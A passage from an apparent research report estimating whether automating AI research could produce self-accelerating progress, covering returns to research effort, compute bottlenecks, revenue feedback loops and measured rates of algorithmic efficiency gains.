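Burtsev simulates three such networks on a scale from 0, today's capability, to 1, the limit of the current research paradigm. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI, broad competence across many tasks) at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. In the network of closed laboratories, the leader has an internal factor of exactly one and shares little, and the step from AGI to ASI takes 6.1 years. In the open network, every laboratory has a factor below one and research effort is 20 per cent lower, but strong sharing shortens the step to 2.8 years. The third network, with global competition, has 20 per cent more effort than the first and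 a slower exchange of ideas. It reaches AGI earliest, after 9 years, but takes about 4.5 more to reach ASI. The networks differ in several invented values at once, so the simulations do not show that openness is faster in reality.

There is little evidence about how improvements actually move between laboratories. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Their developers may be catching up by copying or by finding the same improvements independently, and the lag is consistent with either. To fill in the matrix, an observer would have to record which laboratory each improvement in a new model came from and how long it took to arrive.

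### When AI pays for its own chips

Compute has so far counted as an outside input, but a company can use the revenue from a better model to buy more of it. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and can do a knowledge worker's job. If its work brought in $20 an hour, the profit would soon cover the cost of more chips.

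Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the threshold for the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, growth becomes explosive if feedback through technology and reinvested output together outweighs the diminishing returns to research. Their column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, also states this condition in terms of money: a dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

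They estimate that AI would need to take over only 13 per cent of tasks if it did so equally in every sector. Automating a task in chip research counts about ten times as much towards this threshold as automating one in the production of final goods. In another calculation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. If automation were only just above the threshold, however, output could take many decades to become infinite.

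The 13 per cent figure assumes that tasks only people can do never hold back the rest. If the economy needed every task in fixed proportions, as in Tadepalli's extreme case, automating 13 per cent of them would raise output by at most 15 per cent. According to Benjamin Jones (2025), not to be confused with Charles Jones, how much AI speeds up a field of research depends on the share of tasks AI does, its productivity at them and the strength of such bottlenecks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

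Cunningham and colleagues show that the same reasoning can apply to a single company. They add two terms to R, one for revenue spent on training compute and data and one for revenue spent on research compute. Take the earlier laboratory with an R of 0.6, and suppose that

- 1 per cent better algorithms, or 1 per cent more training compute, makes its models 1 per cent more capable;
- models that are 1 per cent more capable bring in 0.3 per cent more revenue, and compute purchases rise in step;
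- 1 per cent more research compute raises the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 0.3 per cent of its value.

Leaving data aside, training compute adds 0.3 and research compute adds 0.225 (0.3 times 0.3, divided by the $\beta$ of 0.4), bringing the total to 1.125. The company could therefore keep accelerating on its own earnings, although its research would slow if its stock of chips stayed fixed. Anyone who reports that a company has crossed the threshold should say which case they mean, and should separate chips bought with AI revenue from chips bought with investors' money, which can arrive before there is any revenue.

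The money loop is slower because a company has to sell its product, order chips and find buildings and electricity for them. With a factor of 1.5 and a two-year cycle, a lead takes at least 3.4 years to double, compared with ten months for a half-year cycle. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main estimate partly for this reason.

The slower loops may still be stronger. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that if AI did all the work of improving AI, the chance of accelerating progress would be roughly 50 per cent for software alone, 65 per cent for chip design and technology alone, and 80 per cent for chip production alone. These are rough judgements from 2025 that ignore regulation and other human obstacles. To follow the money loop, an observer should record how much extra revenue a more capable model brings in, how much of it the company spends on compute,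 and how long the new chips take to start running.

### How acceleration runs out

A long series of ever faster doublings can still end. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite world population, whose last five doublings took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Population growth has since slowed. Ord lists several things that could stop AI well before it reached the highest possible intelligence, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data.

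Burtsev's main scenarios, which differ only in the recursive gain $a$, show how much can happen before such a limit. The values of R in the table follow from his formula.

| Scenario | Recursive gain | Highest R | Capability where R falls below one | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | – | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | – | 21.4 | 52.8 |
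| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 0.67 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 0.87 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the 24 years in the first row to match expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, so only the differences between rows are informative. In the third row, R barely exceeds one, yet the step from AGI to ASI takes 12 years instead of 72. Much of that speedup comes from feedback while R is below one. A series of readings that shows how fast R is rising or falling is therefore more informative than a single reading or the date when R crosses one.

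A limit on one part of the work can have the same effect. As a numerical example of the growth spurts described by Cunningham and colleagues, suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Repeatedly halving the compute used by the second process reduces the total from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then about 56, but never below 50. The second process's share of the total falls from a half to a third to a fifth. R falls in proportion to that share, so a loop that starts with an R of 1.5 is at 1.0 after the first halving and 0.6 after the second. The warning sign would be a growing share of compute used by the process that AI cannot improve, so an observer should record compute use separately for each part of the work.

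Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Data could also slow progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* notes that developers currently draw on human work to improve their training data, and that AI above human level would have to create better data from scratch. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce better data than humans can.

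### Faster at research but not at everything else

Acceleration could also be confined to the skills that improve algorithms. Suppose a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency doubles in eight months, then seven, then six, while the gain in broad capability from each doubling shrinks from 10 points to 8 to 6.4. Research is accelerating, but growth in broad capability slows from 1.25 points a month to 1.14 to 1.07. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this could happen if ordinary scaling is enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while a lack of data holds back its other skills. They expect a narrow acceleration would probably also include much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

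An observer therefore needs one score for work on algorithms and another for tasks whose results are hard to check. METR's time horizon cannot serve as both. Ord points out that it could become infinite once a model performed the kinds of task in the benchmark with perfect reliability, even if the model still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

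## How large are the returns to research effort, and does compute limit them?

The strength of the research loop depends first on r, the returns to research effort. Economists have estimated r from the record of human research, with central values from 0.83 to 3.5 for different kinds of software. But computing power was growing fast in the years they studied, so AI researchers who had to share a fixed stock of chips would probably achieve less.

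### Dividing one growth rate by another

If efficiency and effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. A laboratory that doubles its efficiency three times while doubling its effort twice has an r of 1.5. This follows from the Jones equation, in which growing effort speeds up the growth of efficiency and harder ideas slow it down:

$$\frac{d\ln g}{dt}=\lambda\,g_E-\beta\,g$$

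Here $g$ is the growth rate of efficiency and $g_E$ is the growth rate of effort. As long as $g$ stays constant, the two terms on the right cancel, so $g/g_E$ equals $\lambda/\beta$, which is r.

The shortcut of dividing current growth rates gives the wrong r when the growth rate of effort changes. With the earlier values of 0.6 for $\lambda$ and 0.4 for $\beta$, the true r is 1.5. A laboratory whose effort has long doubled once a year, and whose efficiency has doubled 1.5 times a year, might start doubling its effort twice a year. Efficiency growth takes time to respond, so the shortcut at first gives 0.75. It gives 1.05 after one year and 1.26 after two, although the true r has not changed.

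Laboratories may now be in this position. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite this figure, think steady growth describes the past reasonably well but do not expect it to continue if feedback from AI becomes strong.

Effort is also hard to add up, because it includes both people and compute. The economists weight the growth of each input by its share of the research budget. A laboratory minimizing costs moves money between staff and chips until the last dollar spent on either yields the same progress. An input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. If the laboratory misjudges, the shares still reflect how much its managers believe each input contributes.

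Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, based on efficiency, staff and chips each roughly tripling every year. They leave out the growth of research inference compute because its share of spending is unknown and probably still low. The highest estimate of efficiency growth they list, tenfold a year, would raise r to 2.1. Tadepalli uses growth rates of 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research labour, which give a ratio of 1.07, but his ranges for the two rates are wide enough that the ratio could be below 0.4 or above 3.

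### The record from chess and other software

The historical estimates come mostly from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), in which Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed methods for measuring research productivity. Their best data are on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each change they adopt improves the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. More computing time also improves the rating, so the researchers could convert each gain into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

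The other fields have no such continuous record. For each, the researchers had one average growth rate of efficiency over several years, and they measured effort by the number of different people publishing relevant work. They started with a wide range of possible values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and gave more weight to those that fitted the growth rate.

| Software | Measure of efficiency | Central estimate of r |
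|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | Computing time for equal playing strength | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (allocating limited resources) | Speed of solving | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Compute needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Training data needed | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking logical formulas) | Speed of solving | 3.5 |

None of these values is clearly above or below one. The standard error for chess is 0.15, so an r slightly above one would also fit the data. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess, where the data are best, but concludes that an r above one for software is very plausible. Estimates are much lower for research across the whole US economy, where a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32 and Epoch AI's replication found 0.25.

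It is unclear how far findings from a chess program apply to language models. Stockfish is a mature program that volunteers improve in small steps, while AI researchers have repeatedly changed the whole method of training. But AI agents currently do best at the kind of work Stockfish's developers do, proposing small changes and testing them against a clear score.

### Adjusting the record for AI

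In Forethought's March 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from the computer vision estimate of r, 1.4, and adjust it upwards. That estimate is based on training efficiency, which leaves out both methods that let a model produce text faster and improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better scaffolds. These gains multiply with the gains in training. They think counting them could as much as double r, and that new abilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. Their resulting best guess is that r is about 1 to 4.

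They then lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because their scenario holds hardware fixed. In the past, each new generation of chips let researchers try methods at an unexplored scale, where easy ideas were still available. With fixed chips, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale. This correction and the two doublings before it are all judgements.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, puts the returns to research effort between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. From this they estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that software progress would accelerate after full automation, at least at first. That percentage adds little information to the range, because their simulation draws from a log-uniform distribution over it, which places 58 per cent of the probability above one, the threshold for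 acceleration.

In their model, r also falls by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles, reaching zero at the highest efficiency software can attain. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to one, where acceleration stops, after a sixth of the possible doublings. If software could improve ten-billion-fold, which is near the middle of their range, acceleration would last for five or six of the 33 doublings. The authors still think it more likely than not that software alone would produce over three years of AI progress at the recent pace within one year. Much of that would come from the jump in speed when automation arrives (their median estimate is eightfold) rather than from later acceleration.

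These figures cannot be compared directly with the 1.4 for computer vision, because Davidson and Houlden have already reduced r to account for a fixed supply of experiment compute. Applying a compute penalty to their 1.2 would count the same loss twice.

### Ho and Whitfill's critique

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that both the data and the models behind such estimates are weak. Their case is persuasive partly because they made new estimates, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report these estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI. Language models have the highest central value, with a 90 per cent range of 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for computer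 vision and reinforcement learning both include one, and the wider runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Paper counts miss much of the research effort. People who train models inside companies often publish nothing, and ideas also cross between fields. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network and were inspired by research in computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves that research out, but adding all vision papers would include much work that never helped a language model.

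Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried a measure based on one company, OpenAI. Its staff was growing about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models tripled. With compute at two-thirds of the research budget, these figures give an r of about 0.96, half the value obtained by counting papers for the same field.

The company measure has the opposite gap, because it omits the outside research that OpenAI learns from. Suppose a laboratory triples both its effort and its efficiency every year, so that r appears to be 1. If half of the relevant research happens at universities, where effort grows only 1.5-fold a year, total effort grows more slowly than the laboratory's own and r is 1.46. Ho and Whitfill think the true value may well be higher than an estimate based on a company's own inputs, though ideas from universities may be less useful if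 they fail at the scale of the largest models.

The output data are no better. With only an average growth rate, the researchers must assume that efficiency improved at a constant pace, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. The researchers also cannot separate $\lambda$ from $\beta$ using a single growth rate. Their estimate of $\lambda$, averaged over the three fields, is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers working at once more than doubles the work done. This contradicts the idea that researchers working in parallel make each other less productive.

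The sizes of the two exponents affect how quickly progress speeds up, even when r stays the same. Using the averages of 1.40 and 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within 17 months of full automation if nothing else held it back. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.39, but by the same method the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

Ho and Whitfill also object to the Jones model itself. Economists built it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, while an automated laboratory might multiply its research labour by a thousand. Like Tadepalli, they also object to treating better AI as more AI. Greater intelligence might help research far more than additional AIs would, which would raise r. But if the output of research is itself intelligence, that output has plausibly grown more slowly than effective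 compute, which would lower r.

Ho and Whitfill propose replacing some of this statistical work with experiments. A laboratory could vary training data and algorithms separately to find out how much of the apparent progress in software is really progress in data. It could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much they improve the algorithms. It could also test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies have the chips for a full-scale test, and Ho and Whitfill concede that experimenters could still interpret good data with a bad model.

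### How well can labour replace compute?

AI researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea for a better training method. If a laboratory had a hundred times as many researchers and no more chips, each would get a hundredth of the experiment compute. They could respond by choosing experiments more carefully, fixing mistakes before a run starts and learning more from each result. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily researchers' work can replace compute in this way. Formally, it is the percentage by which a laboratory minimising its costs raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute.

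Labour and compute are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above one and complements if it is below one. If it is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions. The table shows how much total research effort would grow if labour increased while compute stayed fixed. It uses the standard constant-elasticity formula and assumes that the two inputs matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
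|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Small differences in $\sigma$ have little effect when labour increases tenfold, but a very large effect when it increases by as much as automation might allow. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that if $\sigma$ is 0.83, an unlimited number of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. Models of AI and economic growth usually assume a value between 0.5 and 0.67, and Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. These values come largely from studies of how machines replace workers across whole economies, so they are weak evidence about AI laboratories.

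Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what each case implies for a laboratory that has automated all its research and has a fixed stock of chips. If $\sigma$ is above one, growth is eventually explosive whenever r is above one. If $\sigma$ is exactly one, r multiplied by the weight of labour in research must exceed one. For example, if compute has a weight of two-thirds and labour one-third, r must exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill apply this adjustment to their own estimates, and all the central values fall below one.

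If $\sigma$ is below one, labour eventually stops helping. Explosive growth would then require ideas to become easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Acceleration could still sustain itself for a limited time. With the table's $\sigma$ of 0.83, a 1 per cent increase in labour at first raises effort by 0.5 per cent, so R is above one if r is above 2. After labour has grown tenfold, r must exceed 2.6, and after a hundredfold increase it must exceed 3.5. A loop that starts above the threshold could therefore run for several doublings before limited compute stops it.

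### Two answers from the same four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure $\sigma$, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the laboratories bought much more of it per employee. The size of that response gives an estimate of $\sigma$ because it reflects how readily the laboratories substitute computing power for researchers.

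The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If this estimate is right, the two are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated $\sigma$ with a different input, dividing research compute by the compute used for training. They did this because researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models. As those models grow, each experiment takes more compute, so a laboratory with ten times the chips may be able to run no more useful experiments than before. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers, and the estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is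 zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

The contrast held in most checks, including one that used only DeepMind, whose wage data are the best. Limiting the data to 2020 and later lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 1.49. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered it to 0.89, which Whitfill and Wu call qualitatively similar, although it is below one. The evidence for easy substitution is therefore less solid than it looks from the 2.58 estimate alone.

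The estimate near zero has a more basic weakness, which is that it assumes a constant number of experiments near the frontier. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory in every year used one-third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make their estimate badly wrong. The statistical method adjusts for any constant ratio, so an error in the one-third figure wouldn't matter, but a ratio that changed over the years would distort both estimates.

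### Where the research compute goes

The true ratio seems to be very different. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and compared the total with reports of the company's compute spending. Final runs took only about 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024, and the rest went on work that did not directly produce a released model.

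Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their finances when they listed on the stock market. The spending outside final training runs covers trial runs at various sizes, model-generated training data, and unreleased models. This includes more than experiments in the strict sense, and no published breakdown shows how much of it researchers need to test new ideas.

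Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Companies that follow the leaders could in principle save on experiments by copying methods that others have already tested, but this evidently does not replace most of a company's own trials.

This spending pattern shows that laboratories value experiments highly, and it supports giving compute a large weight in research effort. It does not show that compute and labour are complements. A laboratory might buy many experiments because it can't do without them, or because chips are a cheaper way to make progress than hiring more researchers. If the second explanation is right, cheap AI researchers would lead it to buy fewer experiments.

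No laboratory has yet had to do research with a fixed stock of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold. While this growth continues, compute may limit research without stopping it from accelerating. There is little direct evidence so far of what would happen if the growth ended.

### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

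Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laboratory doubles its training efficiency, it can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. AI labour and the supply of experiments then grow together, and the compute penalty disappears whatever the value of $\sigma$. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm so efficient that a researcher could train a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop.

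The argument fails if useful experiments must grow with the best models. An efficiency gain that reduces the compute an experiment needs also makes the best model more capable, so the experiments researchers need become more demanding at the same rate. Whitfill and Wu make this assumption in the version that produced an estimate near zero. Much of the disagreement about compute is over whether the assumption is true.

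Small experiments can be informative. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its training compute. But learning from runs a thousandth of full size multiplies the number of experiments a laboratory can run by a thousand only once. To keep that number growing on fixed chips, researchers would have to keep improving their extrapolation so that they could learn from runs a ten-thousandth of full size, then a hundred-thousandth. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly bring such improvements, and they consider the evidence on compute mixed.

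An experiment that uses little compute may also lead to a method that helps only in a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the level of compute. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. There is evidence that past algorithmic progress favoured large models. This may be inherent to algorithms, or researchers who expected more chips every year may have had no reason to look for methods that work well at smaller scale.

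The opinions of researchers at AI companies do not settle the question either. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five of them considered a company that replaces each employee with 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast. They expected experiment compute to become a bottleneck and, on average, estimated a fivefold overall speed-up, which Forethought converts into about tenfold for software alone. That is roughly what 900 times the labour would produce if $\sigma$ were one and labour had a weight of about a third, in line with the budget shares.

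Other interviews suggest a weaker role for compute. Researchers consulted for the scenario *AI 2027* thought they would work 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If compute had a weight of two-thirds and $\sigma$ were one, they would work nearly 80 per cent more slowly. The two groups of interviewees considered very different changes, and researchers who have always had compute may underestimate how much they rely on it.

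### How a laboratory could find out

The most direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this would be expensive, and that a laboratory could save money by varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. The results would apply to AI labour, which matters most for the loop, but only on tasks that AI can already do.

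A laboratory could also publish its yearly spending on staff, experiments and research inference compute. For some leading companies, outsiders can't calculate even the share of spending that goes to each. Epoch AI, for example, could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses in its breakdown of company spending. A record of how often results from small runs held up in large ones would be just as useful, because it would show whether extrapolation is improving.

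The cheapest method Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to survey research managers about how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice of both. Suppose a manager answers 1.3 times, 1.4 times and 2 times the current progress. If $\sigma$ were one, the product of the first two answers would equal the third. The product here is only 1.82, so this manager regards researchers and compute as complements. A product above 2 would indicate substitutes.

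Doubling is a small change for this purpose. With equal weights and no loss from researchers duplicating each other's work, the product of the first two answers would be 1.78 for a $\sigma$ of 0.5 and 2.12 for a $\sigma$ of 2, and few managers could judge their team's progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. Asking about ten times the researchers and ten times the compute would work better. The third answer would then be 10, and the product of the first two would be 3.3 for a $\sigma$ of 0.5 and nearly 19 for a $\sigma$ of 2.

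## How fast is algorithmic efficiency doubling, and what would a change show?

Self-sustaining acceleration would keep shortening the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency, so this is an obvious indicator to watch. Current estimates range from two months to almost two years, mostly because researchers measure different things. Several ordinary causes could also shorten the doubling time without self-sustaining acceleration.

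### Subtracting the compute

According to Cunningham and colleagues, researchers usually estimate a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency as a residual, because nobody observes it directly. They measure how much more capable models have become, work out how much of the gain extra training compute can explain, and credit the rest to better methods.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much better methods contributed to the growth in METR's time horizons. These doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because the developers trained every size in a family with much the same methods. Ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, a 3.3-fold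 gain would take about 14 times the compute. Training compute grew only about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.4 a year for better methods. Their full calculation, with compute estimates for individual models, gives 3.5. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 37, and the result depends heavily on two model families.

A yearly factor $x$ corresponds to a doubling time, in months, of

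$$12\times\frac{\ln 2}{\ln x}$$

For threefold growth a year this is 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or 7.6 months. For tenfold growth it is 3.6 months.

### Why the estimates disagree

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), only covers language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain a year. The study covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and left out the post-training that now teaches models to reason and use tools. It also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho calls this assumption of his own study clearly false, and he cites a criticism by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could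 be as much as nine times lower.

Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency across all of training, including post-training, improves tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He says this guess might change from one day to the next. The pretraining estimates he collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error ranges.

Many of these estimates track the least compute that any model has needed to reach a chosen level of capability. With few models to compare, this method can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year. The results also depend on the level chosen. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) calculated that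 the compute required halved every 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88 per cent.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, applied a similar method to models from 2023 to 2025. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This rate measures how quickly developers find ways to match an existing model's capabilities with less compute. It probably overstates how fast the leading developer is improving, because followers can train on the leader's outputs.

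At the other extreme, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual improvements by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They accounted for efficiency gains of only about 2.1-fold a year in pretraining the largest models, and less for small ones.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.5 | 21 |
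| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 11 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 7.6 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Pretraining and some post-training, 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Ho | All training, best guess in early 2026 | 10 | 3.6 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 3–2 |

The table cannot show whether progress has sped up. The later estimates are mostly higher, but they also include more of the training process and use different methods.

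### Improvements that need more compute

Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute training then needed. Most had reduced the compute by less than half. Even with published estimates for the improvements they could not test, the total efficiency gain at small scale from 2012 to 2023 was about 76-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period.

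Much of the difference may come from scale. The researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023 gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies the efficiency gain by 3.7 at that scale, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer and the better balance account for 88 per cent of that total.

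Measured efficiency can therefore keep rising without any new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a laboratory that trains ever larger models with one unchanged design, increasing its compute about fourfold a year. Its efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, doubling every 17 months, but doesn't grow at all when measured against a standard transformer. The gains against the LSTM would stop if the laboratory stopped adding compute. If compute grew eightfold a year instead, the doubling time against the LSTM would fall to about 12 months, which an observer could mistake for an acceleration in research.

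Since self-sustaining acceleration requires progress with a fixed stock of chips, only gains available at today's scale should count. An observer could check for them by training models with each year's methods at the same few levels of compute. This would miss some valuable methods, because one that helps in a very large run may look useless in a small one.

The evidence for such strong scale-dependence is uncertain. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Ho points out that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. He also notes that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale, though he thinks both matter.

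### Matching GPT-2

When the performance target and hardware are fixed, efficiency gains can be measured without subtracting the effect of added hardware. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, people try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set level of performance as fast as possible, always on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, halving it every 4.4 months on average.

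Much of this speedup came from applying techniques that already existed. METR classified the records with the help of an AI model and credited a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contestants took directly from papers and software libraries, 3.0 to techniques they adapted, and 1.6 to ideas that began in the competition. At that pace, the new ideas alone would have taken about 32 months to halve the training time.

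The rate is also slower over a longer period. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that from 2019 to 2026 the number of calculations needed to match GPT-2 fell 1.6-fold a year with the same training data, and about 2.2-fold a year with better data and better use of it. The 700-fold fall in training time that Cunningham and colleagues cite covers the same years but also includes gains from methods that make the chips perform each calculation faster.

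| What the measure counts | Period | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Training time in the competition | 2024–2026 | 4.4 |
| Training time on fixed hardware | 2019–2026 | 8.9 |
| Calculations, with better data | 2019–2026 | 10.5 |
| Calculations, with the same data | 2019–2026 | 17.5 |

The competition is especially useful because each record comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed. Gundlach thinks progress there has recently sped up. But METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which looked for a change of pace around January 2026 across many public series, found no dramatic acceleration in the discovery of optimisations. Laboratories may have made discoveries they did not publish.

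Even a clear acceleration in the records would be hard to interpret, because nobody logs the failed attempts or the hours and compute that went into the successful ones. More contestants could produce the same acceleration as better AI assistance. Some of the tricks also work only on very small models. As the times get shorter, fixed delays such as loading the data make up a larger share of the measured time.

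### Price is a different quantity

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 13-fold a year, or halving every 3.2 months. This is the cost of running a model, not training one, and prices also fall when chips get cheaper or competition forces companies to accept lower profits.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of achieving a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell about 5 to 10-fold a year. To remove the effect of shrinking profits, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell for close to what they cost to run because any company can host them. After they also divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was about threefold a year.

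This is consistent with the threefold estimate for pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the two with a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and all three imply halving times of six to eight months. The match may be a coincidence, though, because one figure is for training and another is for running models.

Correcting for hardware is also difficult. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because an agent's speed also depends on memory and the connections between chips. Someone who corrected only for the price of raw computation would mistakenly credit some of the hardware improvement to algorithms.

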